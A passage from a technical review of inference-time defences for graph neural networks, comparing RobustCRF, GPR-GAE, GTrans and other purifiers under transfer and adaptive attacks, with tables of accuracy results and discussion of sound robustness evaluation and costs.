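| RobustGCN | noise | +1.47 | +0.28 | +1.12 | +1.54 |
| GCORN | noise | +0.93 | +1.12 | −0.06 | −0.82 |
| NoisyGCN | noise | +2.48 | +0.21 | +0.58 | −2.97 |
| RobustGCN | PGD | +0.01 | −0.04 | +0.12 | −2.71 |
| GCORN | PGD | +0.33 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.54 |
| NoisyGCN | PGD | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.35 | +0.54 |

Adding RobustCRF raises accuracy under PGD on Cora from 68.45% to 68.46% for RobustGCN, from 73.32% to 73.65% for GCORN, and from 76.29% to 76.48% for NoisyGCN. Across the three citation graphs, eight of the nine changes under PGD are gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more gains would occur about 2% of the time. The changes are also much smaller than one would expect between separately trained models, which suggests that Abbahaddou and colleagues ran the same models with and without RobustCRF.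 The effect may well be real, but the largest gain is about a third of a percentage point.

The gains under random noise are larger. RobustGCN's accuracy on Cora improves by 4.3 standard errors, but this recovers only 1.47 of the 10 points lost to the noise. The largest gain, 2.48 points for NoisyGCN on Cora, is doubtful because it brings the accuracy to 81.07%, exactly the combination's accuracy on the clean graph. Either RobustCRF undid all the damage in this one case or someone copied a number into the wrong row. The changes on Texas, which has few test nodes, are too erratic to interpret.

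These combinations cover only attacks on features. Abbahaddou and colleagues tested the version for altered links only on a plain GCN. They list one pair of settings per graph, so they presumably used that pair for all four models.

### Purifiers on other architectures

Lee and Park tested GPR-GAE with a wider range of classifiers. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP works like GPRGNN, but with fixed coefficients instead of learned ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora for the clean graph and under PRBCD at $\epsilon=0.5$. Lee and Park computed the attack separately for each classifier alone and for each combination of classifier and purifier.

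| Classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with GPR-GAE | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 79.4 | 29.3 | 61.3 |
| GAT | 76.4 | 76.0 | 21.4 | 59.9 |
| GPRGNN | 81.4 | 81.6 | 33.1 | 64.2 |
| APPNP | 82.1 | 81.6 | 32.6 | 64.3 |

GPR-GAE adds 31 to 39 percentage points of accuracy under attack and changes clean accuracy by at most half a point. This is the best evidence that any of these defences helps different architectures. The result makes sense because the purifier is trained without a classifier, so the same trained purifier can serve all four architectures. Lee and Park report the same pattern on four other graphs, but on OGB-arXiv they tested only a GCN.

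Jin and colleagues ran GTrans with GCN, GAT, GPRGNN and GraphSAGE, which handles a node's own vector separately from those of its neighbours. The test data differed from the training data for reasons other than an attack, for example because it contained newer papers. GTrans improved the result in 20 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and 16 of these improvements were statistically significant at the 10% level.

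The dataset mattered more than the architecture. All four models improved significantly on OGB-arXiv and on Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions. None improved significantly on FB-100, a collection of Facebook networks, and three did slightly worse there.

#### Repairing a graph with one model and reading it with another

GTrans uses a particular model's gradients, so its repairs might suit only that model. To check, Jin and colleagues gave 30% of the nodes in Cora random features, repaired the graph using one trained model, and had another classify the nodes. They used four models, including AirGNN, a GNN designed to cope with abnormal features. Each row of the table shows one model's accuracy in classifying the nodes, in per cent, with columns for no repair and for each model's repair.

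| Classified by | No repair | GCN's repair | APPNP's repair | AirGNN's repair | GAT's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 44.3 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| APPNP | 48.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 60.4 |
| AirGNN | 58.5 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| GAT | 21.2 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 54.6 |

Every repair helped every model. Only AirGNN did best with its own repair, and GAT did 10 points better with AirGNN's repair than with its own. A defender could therefore repair the graph using a substitute model and pass the result to the protected model, without needing the protected model's gradients.

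(The GCN's accuracy without repair, 44.29% before rounding, is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, that is the figure for OGB-arXiv, while the one for Cora is 36.35%. The lower figure also fits the improvement of 31 points that Jin and colleagues mention in the text.)

The known training labels may explain why the repairs transfer so well. In a separate test on Cora with the same amount of noise, GTrans raised a GCN's accuracy to 66.8% with the labels alone, but to only 48.7% with the self-supervised loss alone. Labels push the graph towards one that any competent model should classify correctly. The self-supervised loss depends more on one model's hidden vectors, and Jin and colleagues didn't test whether repairs based on it alone transfer. They also tested transfer only with noisy features. Against altered links, they tested GTrans with a GCN on OGB-arXiv.

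### Dependence on the graph

The Jaccard filter requires no information from the classifier, but it fails on PolBlogs, which has no node features. In Abbahaddou and colleagues' tests, a GCN with this filter scores 51.81% on PolBlogs, which is close to chance for two classes. An undefended GCN scores 95.16% on the clean graph.

Abbahaddou and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the filter probably deleted every link. Software often replaces missing features with a unique marker for each node, so no two nodes share any features. The filtered GCN also has exactly the same accuracy and standard deviation under DICE as on the clean graph, which is what we would expect if no links were left.

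SVD filtering doesn't use features, and in the same tests it helps only on PolBlogs. It raises accuracy under DICE by 1.4 points there but lowers it by 4 to 6 points on Cora, CoraML and CiteSeer.

Filters that remove links between dissimilar nodes can also fail when genuine links usually join dissimilar nodes. Lee and Park give a homophily rate of 0.23 for Chameleon, a graph with 8,854 links. If that rate is the share of links within a class, a filter that removed every link between classes would delete 77% of the links, or about 6,800. On Cora it would delete 20%. A real filter compares features rather than classes, so the damage would depend on how closely the two are related. Lee and Park did not test the Jaccard filter on Chameleon, but they report that GPR-GAE improved robustness there with all four classifiers. GPR-GAE can adapt because it trains on each graph and learns which links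 are normal in it.

#### Settings that do not carry over

GPR-GAE needs the least tuning. Lee and Park used the same main settings on every graph except OGB-arXiv, where they deleted 50% instead of 20% of the links during training and worked in batches. RobustCRF uses a different radius or $\sigma$ for almost every graph and kind of attack.

GTrans has a budget for how many links it may change, and the best budget depends on how the graph has been corrupted. Jin and colleagues tried budgets from 0.5% to 30% of the links in OGB-arXiv. With noisy features, accuracy stayed between 64.6% and 64.8% across these budgets. After an attack that changed 20% of the links, accuracy rose from 56.7% with the smallest budget to 63.5% with the largest, and had not levelled off. A defender who chooses a small budget because they expect noise could therefore lose nearly seven points of accuracy if the graph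 is attacked instead.

#### Large graphs

Graph size also limits some defences, regardless of the classifier. On OGB-arXiv, Lee and Park could not run SVD filtering or GOOD-AT for lack of memory, and Jin and colleagues could not run SVD filtering for the same reason. GPR-GAE fits on a 24 GB card because it can process the links in batches. GTrans needed only 3.9 GB and 2.6 seconds on OGB-arXiv, but with at most ten optimisation steps, whereas the tests against attacks used 50.

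SVD filtering's memory problem may be avoidable. A GCN only has to multiply the adjacency matrix by the node vectors, and it can do this using the strongest patterns SVD finds, without rebuilding the full matrix. Storing 100 patterns for OGB-arXiv would take about 135 MB. But the defender would need to change the classifier to accept these patterns as input, so this version of the filter would not work with a model that accepts only an ordinary graph.

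### Untested models and tasks

None of the papers on RobustCRF, GPR-GAE and GTrans tests a graph transformer, a model in which every node can exchange information with every other node. Links in such a model may only provide extra information, such as the number of steps between two nodes. Deleting one false link could then change the distances between many pairs of nodes. It is also unclear how a graph transformer should use GPR-GAE's fractional links, since half a link has no obvious meaning when counting steps.

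The three papers don't test graph classification either, in which a model gives one label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Li and Wang's certified vote does cover this task. Abbahaddou and colleagues say their approach applies to a wide range of tasks, and their formula suits graph classification because each node of the conditional random field is already a whole graph.

The published settings wouldn't carry over to molecules, though. The radius for Cora is 2% of the links, rounded down, which is zero for a molecule with 30 bonds, so every copy would be identical to the input and RobustCRF would change nothing. With a larger radius, flipping a single bond could produce a different molecule with a different correct label, so it would no longer be safe to assume that similar graphs should get similar predictions. A similarity filter could do even more harm, because it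 might treat the bond between a carbon and an oxygen atom as an attack.

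## Do the gains survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Researchers measured most of the accuracy gains in the last four sections against attacks computed for an undefended classifier. These transfer attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker wastes part of the budget on changes that the defence undoes. In the first section's example, a filter removed all three original false links but kept seven that an attacker had chosen to satisfy its rule.

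### What a sound test requires

The attacker has to aim at everything between the received graph and the final prediction. With a purifier $P$ in front of the classifier, the evasion problem from the first section becomes

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\;\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(P(\tilde A,X)),\,y\big)$$

For a defence that acts on the output, the smoothing or voting step belongs inside the loss in the same way.

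The gradients also have to be correct for this whole chain. A hard threshold interrupts them, and a purifier with many steps can make them vanish or explode. The search then fails to find an attack, so the defence looks robust. An evaluator who uses a smooth approximation of the defence to search for attacks still has to measure the final accuracy on the unmodified defence.

If the defence draws random copies, the attacker has to average over them. Suppose that adding a certain link helps the attacker, with an average gradient of 0.1, but single measurements vary across the copies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient from one draw has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the average of 100 draws has the right sign 98% of the time.

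Comparing an adaptive attack with the transfer attack catches many faulty tests. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the transfer attack, so the adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. If it does less, it is probably badly designed.

### Seven graph defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against seven well-known defences: the Jaccard and SVD filters, ProGNN, GNNGuard, RobustGCN, Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND, which trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features removed. They chose the seven before running any experiments. They tuned both the defences and the undefended GCN to resist adaptive attacks, so poor default settings can't explain the results.

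To compare defences across attack budgets, they plotted accuracy against the number of altered links and measured the area under the curve. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links, because a defender would do better without the graph if accuracy fell below that level.

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by a relative 40% on average (for example, from 0.50 to 0.30) compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. Both change training or architecture, so neither is an inference-time defence.

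Even these results may overstate the defences' robustness. Many researchers have worked on attacking GCNs, while the attacks on the seven defences were new. Future attacks are therefore more likely to lower the defences' scores than the GCN's.

The Jaccard and SVD filters matter most here because a defender can put either in front of a trained model. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to develop a first working attack on the Jaccard filter. The false links that got past it were just as likely to join papers of different classes as those in attacks on a plain GCN, so the filter barely constrained the attacker. The team also tested a version of the filter for continuous features on OGB-arXiv. It helped against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than no filter against an adaptive one.

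The SVD filter took three days to break, but accuracy then fell much further, to below 24% on Cora-ML when the attacker changed only 2% of the links. The successful attacks added links between nodes that already had many, and the filter tends to preserve such links. In Lee and Park's transfer test on PubMed, the same kind of filter had recovered 73% of the lost accuracy. The graphs and budgets differ, but a gap this large shows that a good transfer result is weak evidence of robustness to an informed attacker.

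Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but one that passes may still be weak. They point out that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the test left out the graphs designed against it. In their experiments, the attack designed for a particular defence did the most damage in 15 of 16 comparisons.

### Nine image defences that adjust at prediction time

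Image researchers have tested more defences that act at prediction time. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine that adjust the image or the model for each prediction. "Adaptive" in the title describes the defence, not the attacker. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and usually let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack and how many times longer a prediction takes with the defence.

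| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the hidden values layer by layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Lowers the model's confidence in every class | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
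| Takes one gradient step on a learned loss | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Uses a detector to make the image look unattacked | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores the image's natural structure | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise, removes it and averages ten results | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

(The second row allows only a quarter of the usual change. Its first figure comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of a result that its inventors gave as 50%.)

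Four of the nine defences made the underlying model less robust, three of them by two points or less, and one made no difference. The other four helped models that had little or no robustness. Three of these added six points or less and the last added 33.7, but the best model in the table without a test-time defence reaches 66.6%.

The defence that makes the classifier more certain of the class it has already chosen can't correct a wrong prediction. It appeared to improve accuracy in tests because it disrupted attacks that rely on confidence scores. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the predicted class, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

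The original evaluation of the differential-equation layer used attacks transferred from the underlying model, generated with standard software that returns the original image whenever an attack fails. The attack failed on 53.9% of images, so the layer was tested on clean versions of them. Croce and colleagues measured an accuracy of 60.9% with this procedure, and 52.2% when they made sure that the transferred images were perturbed.

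The defence in the last row is the closest to RobustCRF, because it also averages predictions over random copies. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over 200 draws of the noise to break it. RobustCRF takes 63 times as long as a plain prediction, which is well within the range of these image defences.

Claims of robustness on graphs need the same checks, because researchers working on images made these mistakes in papers at leading conferences. Defences for graphs may not fail in the same way, though. A link is either present or absent, so it can't change gradually as a colour value can, and a purifier for graphs can use information that an image doesn't have.

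### How an incomplete gradient hides a weakness

Some purifiers run an optimisation of their own at prediction time, which makes their gradients easy to get wrong. Such a purifier starts from the received input $z_0$ and repeatedly takes a step of size $\eta$ down a loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_t)$$

If the attacker changes the input slightly, the purifier's gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ changes too. The correct derivative of one step is therefore

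$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t}=I-\eta\,\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(z_t)$$

where $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}$ is the matrix of second derivatives. By default, common machine-learning software treats $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ as a constant here and drops the second term. The attacker then calculates as if the purifier passed every change through untouched.

Suppose an input can change in two directions, and the classifier is three times as sensitive to the first as to the second, with gradient $(3, 1)$. Each purification step shrinks a change in the first direction to a tenth of its size and leaves a change in the second as it is. After five steps, the correct gradient through the purifier and classifier together is $(0.00003, 1)$. An attacker who can make a change of total length 1 puts nearly all of it into the second direction and moves the score by 1.

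With the second term missing, the computed gradient is still $(3, 1)$. The attacker puts most of the change into the direction the purifier removes, so the score moves by only 0.32. If the score starts 0.5 above the threshold, the prediction passes the faulty robustness test, although the correct attack would change it.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found this mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, an image purifier that optimises its input using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The reported accuracies of CLIPure's two versions under attack on CIFAR-10 were 91.1% and 88.0%. Restoring the missing term reduced both to 0.0%.

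Wesego and Rooshenas were presenting a rival purifier, so an independent check would be useful, but they explain the error clearly enough for others to verify it. Their own results also suggest why approximate gradients are risky. The basic version of TARO scored 88.3% in their main tests, which used a simplified gradient, but 71.1% when they followed the full optimisation with a stronger set of attacks. The second test used only 128 images, but chance is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. The simplified gradient may explain only part of it, because the attacks also changed. A version that also learns from examples of attacks held up much better, at 87.5%.

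If an evaluator's gradient omits a term, averaging it over many random draws reduces the noise but doesn't correct the resulting error, so the averaged gradient can still point in the wrong direction.

### The evidence for each graph defence

#### RobustCRF

Abbahaddou and colleagues call their PGD attack on features white-box but don't say whether it also passed through the conditional random field. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that when a paper on a graph defence mentions PGD without further explanation, it almost always means an attack transferred from a GCN. They were writing about attacks on links, but it seems likely that the feature attack was transferred too. The released code should show whether it was.

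An adaptive attack on this version is practical because the corrected prediction is a weighted average of GCN outputs, which have usable gradients. Each correction takes 31 runs of the classifier, so averaging over 20 random draws would take 620 runs per attack step. At the published speed, each step would take about five and a half minutes, plus the time to compute gradients. A long attack could take a day or more on one graphics card, which is still feasible for a paper.

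An adaptive attack might not change the results much. On Cora, RobustCRF's altered copies lie so close to the received features that averaging over them should barely change the gradients, so an attack on the GCN alone should already be close to an adaptive one. The gain under PGD is also only 0.03 points, which leaves almost nothing for a better attack to remove.

The gain of 1.58 points on CiteSeer under random noise is in less doubt, because random noise isn't designed to beat the defence and the test therefore doesn't need an adaptive attacker. The result also fits the researchers' stated interest in average robustness, but it isn't evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

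RobustCRF's version for altered links has weaker support. Abbahaddou and colleagues tested it only with DICE, which doesn't optimise its changes against the GCN or the conditional random field. The method's best result, the 3.32-point gain on PolBlogs, comes from this test. If the method works there by correcting blogs that are just on the wrong side of a boundary, an informed attacker could concentrate on fewer blogs and push each further across. An ordinary gradient-based attack on the links would be a sensible next test, before an adaptive one.

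#### GPR-GAE and the older purifiers

Among inference-time defences without a certificate, GPR-GAE has the best evidence that its gains survive an attacker who knows the defence. Lee and Park attacked the purifier and classifier together, and GPR-GAE still greatly reduced the damage to all four architectures. It is also easier to test with a sound attack than CLIPure. At prediction time its purifier uses no randomness or rounding, and it runs no optimisation of its own, so the evaluator doesn't need second derivatives.

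The PRBCD attack on GPR-GAE may be weaker than it looks, depending on how the code handles fractional links. PRBCD searches with fractional links, but GPR-GAE replaces the weight of every link it receives with its own score. If a candidate link with a weight of 0.01 gets the same score as a full link, the gradient leaves out most of the effect of adding it, even if every derivative is computed correctly.

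A search without gradients would give an independent check. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that, for attacks on single nodes, trying possible link changes one by one and checking the predictions often did more damage than gradient methods. This is too slow for a global attack, but testing a sample of a hundred nodes this way would be enough to reveal a serious problem.

Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with the Jaccard filter, the SVD filter and GOOD-AT only under transfer attacks. This probably overstates the two filters' robustness, given their results against informed attackers elsewhere, so GPR-GAE's true lead over them could be larger than published.

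The comparison is harder to interpret for GOOD-AT. An informed attacker has to get each false link past all 20 detectors, which should be harder than satisfying one fixed rule. But the detectors delete links by a hard cut-off, so a careless adaptive test would have no useful gradients and would overstate the method's robustness. Li and colleagues designed GOOD-AT with informed attackers in mind, but we can't tell from Lee and Park's results whether they succeeded.

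#### GTrans and ProGAP

GTrans is the graph method most like CLIPure. It repairs the received graph by optimising it at prediction time, with 50 steps in the tests against attacks, so a sound attack has to differentiate through every step and include the second derivatives. Jin and colleagues' results under PRBCD would count as adaptive only if their attack did this, because an attack on the GCN alone would miss how the repair changes when the attacker picks different links. Against the strongest version of GTrans, the attack would also have to account for the training labels that guide the repair.

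In their main comparison, Xue and colleagues test ProGAP against poisoning attacks such as Metattack, which normally computes its changes on a simplified GCN. ProGAP's lead in 22 of the 24 attacked settings is therefore mostly evidence of robustness to attacks designed against another model. A full adaptive test would be difficult because ProGAP learns its prompts and a new classification layer from the attacked graph. The attacker would have to account for how each altered link changes that learning and how the trained detector scores the link. Holding the prompts fixed during the attack would be the same kind of mistake as the one in the CLIPure evaluation.

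### Why a certificate doesn't depend on the attacker

A valid certificate avoids these problems because it covers every change within its budget, so nobody has to find the worst attack or compute its gradient. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the classifier, the defence and the probabilities used to draw random copies, as long as the attacker cannot predict or control the draws themselves.

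Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% at some budget and an accuracy of 65% under the best known attack at that budget, its accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 50% and 65%. A better attack may lower the upper bound, but it can't bring accuracy below 50% if the certificates are valid.

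With randomised smoothing at the 99% confidence level, the lower limit on the vote share would be too high for, on average, no more than about ten of every 1,000 nodes, and some of those predictions would still be safe.

A certificate guarantees nothing outside its stated budget. A proof for three added links doesn't cover a fourth link or any change to node features. An informed attacker would therefore look for a kind of change that the proof leaves out. Against Li and Wang's certified vote, the attacker would change the target node's own features.

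## Do inference-time defences match training-stage ones?

A fair comparison gives both kinds of defence the same data, attack and budget. In such tests, RobustCRF performs about as well as training-stage defences, mainly because those defences barely improve on an undefended GCN. GPR-GAE is far more robust than adversarially trained models on Cora, but that result comes from its developers. Other groups have mostly tested poisoning or weaker attackers, and training-stage defences did better in several of their tests.

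### RobustCRF and the trained defences

Abbahaddou and colleagues compared RobustCRF with three trained models. The table shows percentage accuracy under the PGD attack on features, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Graph | GCN, undefended | RobustGCN | GCORN | NoisyGCN | RobustCRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.38 (80.66) | 68.45 (77.64) | 73.32 (77.83) | 76.29 (81.04) | 76.41 (80.63) |
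| CiteSeer | 67.57 (70.37) | 64.63 (69.88) | 69.05 (71.68) | 67.09 (70.36) | 67.90 (70.30) |
| PubMed | 74.86 (78.16) | 73.35 (75.58) | 74.49 (76.03) | 75.04 (78.13) | 75.17 (78.20) |
| CS | 86.90 (89.15) | 90.76 (92.05) | 87.07 (88.94) | 88.79 (91.47) | 85.60 (88.16) |

RobustCRF has the highest attacked accuracy on Cora and PubMed, GCORN on CiteSeer and RobustGCN on CS. But on Cora the undefended GCN is only 0.03 points behind RobustCRF and ahead of all three trained defences, so the Cora test can't be used to rank defences.

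Most of the larger differences under attack come from differences in clean accuracy. GCORN leads RobustCRF on CiteSeer by 1.15 points under attack and 1.38 points on the clean graph, so it is a better classifier there but not more robust. On CS, RobustGCN leads RobustCRF by 5.16 points under attack, of which 3.89 are already present on the clean graph. RobustGCN loses less accuracy to the attack on CS than the undefended GCN (1.29 points against 2.25), but on Cora it loses 9.19 points, more than twice the undefended model's loss.

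RobustCRF does better against altered links, at least on PolBlogs. Under DICE, it reaches 90.46% there and the purifier GOOD-AT reaches 90.93%. The trained defences RobustGCN and GNNGuard reach 87.35% and 86.98%, about the same as the undefended GCN's 87.14%. PolBlogs has no node features, which probably limits GNNGuard because it looks for links between dissimilar nodes. RobustCRF also leads both trained defences by about one point on Cora and CoraML, but GNNGuard is slightly ahead on CiteSeer.

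None of these comparisons includes an adversarially trained model. Two of the three trained defences in the PGD tests, GCORN and NoisyGCN, also come from the same research group as RobustCRF, according to the publication list in Abbahaddou's thesis. RobustCRF has matched a few trained defences under mild attacks, but nobody has published a comparison with stronger trained defences.

### GPR-GAE and adversarial training

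Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with adversarial training under a PRBCD attack adapted to each defence. The next table shows percentage accuracy on Cora at a budget of $\epsilon=0.5$, again with clean accuracy in brackets. The self-trained models were trained on pseudo-labels but not on attacked graphs, while the adversarially trained models used both. The purified models are the undefended models with GPR-GAE purifying the graph before they classify it.

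| Classifier | Undefended | Self-trained | Adversarially trained | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.3 (79.4) | 37.2 (82.5) | 34.6 (80.3) | 61.3 (79.4) |
| GAT | 21.4 (76.4) | 24.8 (79.4) | 39.0 (78.8) | 59.9 (76.0) |
| GPRGNN | 33.1 (81.4) | 36.8 (81.1) | 48.5 (79.5) | 64.2 (81.6) |
| APPNP | 32.6 (82.1) | 37.7 (82.3) | 37.8 (81.2) | 64.3 (81.6) |

The purifier outperforms adversarial training by 15.7 points with GPRGNN and by 26.7 with a GCN. Adversarial training helps GPRGNN and GAT a good deal, makes almost no difference to APPNP, and leaves the GCN performing slightly worse than it does with self-training alone.

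A network that ignores links reached 55.9% on Cora in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*. The data split may differ, but all the adversarially trained models in the table are well below that figure, and so is the robust architecture Soft-Median-GDC, at 48.2%. Against an attack this heavy, a defender would do better to discard the graph than to rely on any of these models. Only the purified models still benefit from the links.

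Lee and Park trained against attacks at $\epsilon=0.2$ but tested at 0.5, which weakens the comparison. At $\epsilon=0.1$, well within the training budget, the adversarially trained GPRGNN has an accuracy of 68.0% and the purified one 77.0%. Purification's lead shrinks from 15.7 points to 9, so the low training budget probably explains part of the lead but not most of it. Under LRBCD, which limits the changes at each node, the accuracies at $\epsilon=0.1$ are 73.2% and 77.4%, and a difference that small could be partly due to the choice of split.

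Another possible weakness is that Lee and Park trained the rival method badly. They mostly followed Gosch and colleagues' settings, so their results can easily be checked against the earlier ones. On Cora, under LRBCD at $\epsilon=0.25$, Gosch and colleagues reported 70.0% for their best model, and the better of Lee and Park's two adversarially trained GPRGNNs reaches 68.5%. Both are below the purified model's 76.4%. However, Gosch and colleagues' model had a clean accuracy of 82.4%, slightly above the purified model's 81.6%, so purification has no clear advantage on the clean graph.

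Lee and Park attacked GPR-GAE and the other defences with different losses. They tried eight attack losses and three block sizes on one model of each kind, then used the most damaging loss for each. This was the plain margin between the true class and its nearest rival for GPR-GAE, and the flattened version that Geisler and colleagues introduced for the other defences. Using the same loss throughout would have made the attack weaker on one side.

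Lee and Park report the same ranking on CiteSeer, Cora-ML, PubMed and Chameleon. They didn't run an adaptive attack on OGB-arXiv, because the attacker has to keep the purifier's vectors for every candidate link in memory at once. They suggest this could count as an advantage of their method, but it only rules out one kind of attack. With attacks transferred from a GCN at $\epsilon=0.5$, GPR-GAE reaches 42.3% on OGB-arXiv, while EvenNet, a trained architecture that ignores neighbours an odd number of links away, reaches 39.0%. This 3.3-point lead is much smaller than the 18.4-point lead on CiteSeer in the same kind of test.

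### Does separating the two jobs avoid the trade-off?

Lee and Park attribute their results to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in adversarial training. They argue that a higher training budget would reduce clean accuracy too much, whereas GPR-GAE lets the classifier learn only from clean graphs.

In the published figures, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only slightly compared with self-training, which is the right baseline because it uses pseudo-labels in the same way. Training against PRBCD lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points for the GCN, 1.6 for GPRGNN, 1.1 for APPNP and 0.6 for GAT. Training against LRBCD lowers it by 2.0 points for the GCN and 1.1 for GPRGNN, but raises it by 0.1 for APPNP and 1.3 for GAT. Most of these averages have standard deviations of one to two points. Testing the argument directly would require training the same model at several budgets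 up to 0.5 and recording its clean accuracy each time, but Lee and Park used only 0.2.

Separating the jobs also moves some of the conflict into the purifier. Suppose a graph has 1,000 genuine links, 50 of which join papers with little in common, and an attacker adds 100 false links that look just like those 50. Keeping all 150 leaves the attack intact, but deleting them removes 5% of the genuine links, which may be the only links some papers have. GPR-GAE handles this well on Cora, where it lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points on OGB-arXiv.

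A separate purifier has one practical advantage. If its owner thinks an attack is unlikely, they can switch it off and get the full clean accuracy back. The owner of an adversarially trained model would need a second, ordinary model to do the same.

### Results from other groups

No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of GPR-GAE with adversarial training under evasion. Xue and colleagues compared GPR-GAE with trained defences under poisoning when they tested their own method, ProGAP. The trained defences included GADC, an architecture designed around worst-case changes to the graph. The table shows percentage accuracy on the clean graph and after Metattack changed 25% or 50% of the links.

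| Graph | GNNGuard: clean / 25% / 50% | GADC: clean / 25% / 50% | GPR-GAE: clean / 25% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.5 / 58.0 / 35.7 | 79.6 / 73.7 / 68.2 | 66.1 / 65.4 / 65.2 |
| CiteSeer | 73.7 / 57.6 / 43.8 | 72.8 / 68.9 / 61.0 | 65.2 / 65.5 / 65.0 |
| CoraML | 85.4 / 59.4 / 41.4 | 78.9 / 77.0 / 69.9 | 74.8 / 72.2 / 72.1 |
| PubMed | 86.6 / 70.6 / 68.5 | 82.9 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 84.9 / 84.0 / 81.3 |

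At the lower attack rate, GADC beats GPR-GAE on every graph except PubMed, with a lead of 8.3 points on Cora. At the higher rate, it leads only on Cora. GPR-GAE's accuracy hardly changes under attack, but on Cora it is 13 points below GADC even before the attack. Lee and Park, by contrast, found that GPR-GAE lowered clean accuracy on Cora by less than one point. These results give some reason not to use GPR-GAE on poisoned data, but they are weak evidence about attacks at prediction time.

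Xue and colleagues also ran an adaptive evasion test that did not include GPR-GAE. On Cora, an undefended GCN scored 59.0%, a GCN with the SVD filter 56.8%, GNNGuard 61.5% and Soft-Median-GDC 63.2%. On CiteSeer, the SVD filter gained less than half a point over the undefended GCN, GNNGuard gained 2.7 points and Soft-Median-GDC gained 7.6, though Soft-Median-GDC varied by eight points between runs. The two trained architectures did better than the older SVD filter, but none of the three helped much.

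Trained defences look much stronger in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 453,000 experiments. The attacks each target a single node. When PRBCD could alter one link at prediction time, it changed a GCN's prediction for 32.1% of the targets on Cora, 34.5% on CiteSeer and 29.6% on PubMed. For GNNGuard, the figures were 8.1%, 3.1% and 4.3%.

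GNNGuard's success warrants caution for two reasons. First, the benchmark attacks only nodes that the model has classified correctly, so a defence's score does not fall when it loses clean accuracy. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every link in the graph, which gave it a perfect score against every attack. Second, Ngo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around a particular defence. A simple attack that uses only node degrees and features did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings with a defence, which suggests that the more sophisticated attacks transferred poorly. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' adaptive tests, GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept an advantage over a plain GCN.

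A result on diffusion models also favours changing the training data over purifying it. Diffusion purifiers add noise to a graph until it hides the attacker's changes, then remove the noise step by step with a network that has learned what clean graphs look like. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) presents one such purifier, DiffSP, and *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, 2025) presents another, GDDM. *RGDM* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model to add synthetic structure to the graph. All three methods pass their output to the same robust classifier, SG-GSR.

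After Metattack at a 25% perturbation rate, the synthetic additions give 79.1% accuracy on Cora, compared with 77.2% for GDDM and 76.8% for DiffSP. On CiteSeer, the figures are 75.3%, 71.6% and 71.8%, in the same order. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed the synthetic additions, and it uses a poisoning attack, whereas DiffSP was designed for evasion attacks. The comparison also has no result for SG-GSR on its own, so it doesn't show how much either purifier helps.

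### What each kind costs

Training costs a fixed time $T$, after which a prediction takes roughly as long as before. An inference-time defence adds a time $c$ to every prediction, so its total cost overtakes that of training after

$$N=\frac{T}{c}$$

predictions. RobustCRF adds 16.14 seconds to each one. If retraining took an hour, RobustCRF would become the more expensive choice after $3600/16.14\approx223$ predictions. Each of these labels the whole graph. A library that classifies its papers once a month would take more than 18 years to reach that number, while a service that updates its predictions every minute would reach it in under four hours.

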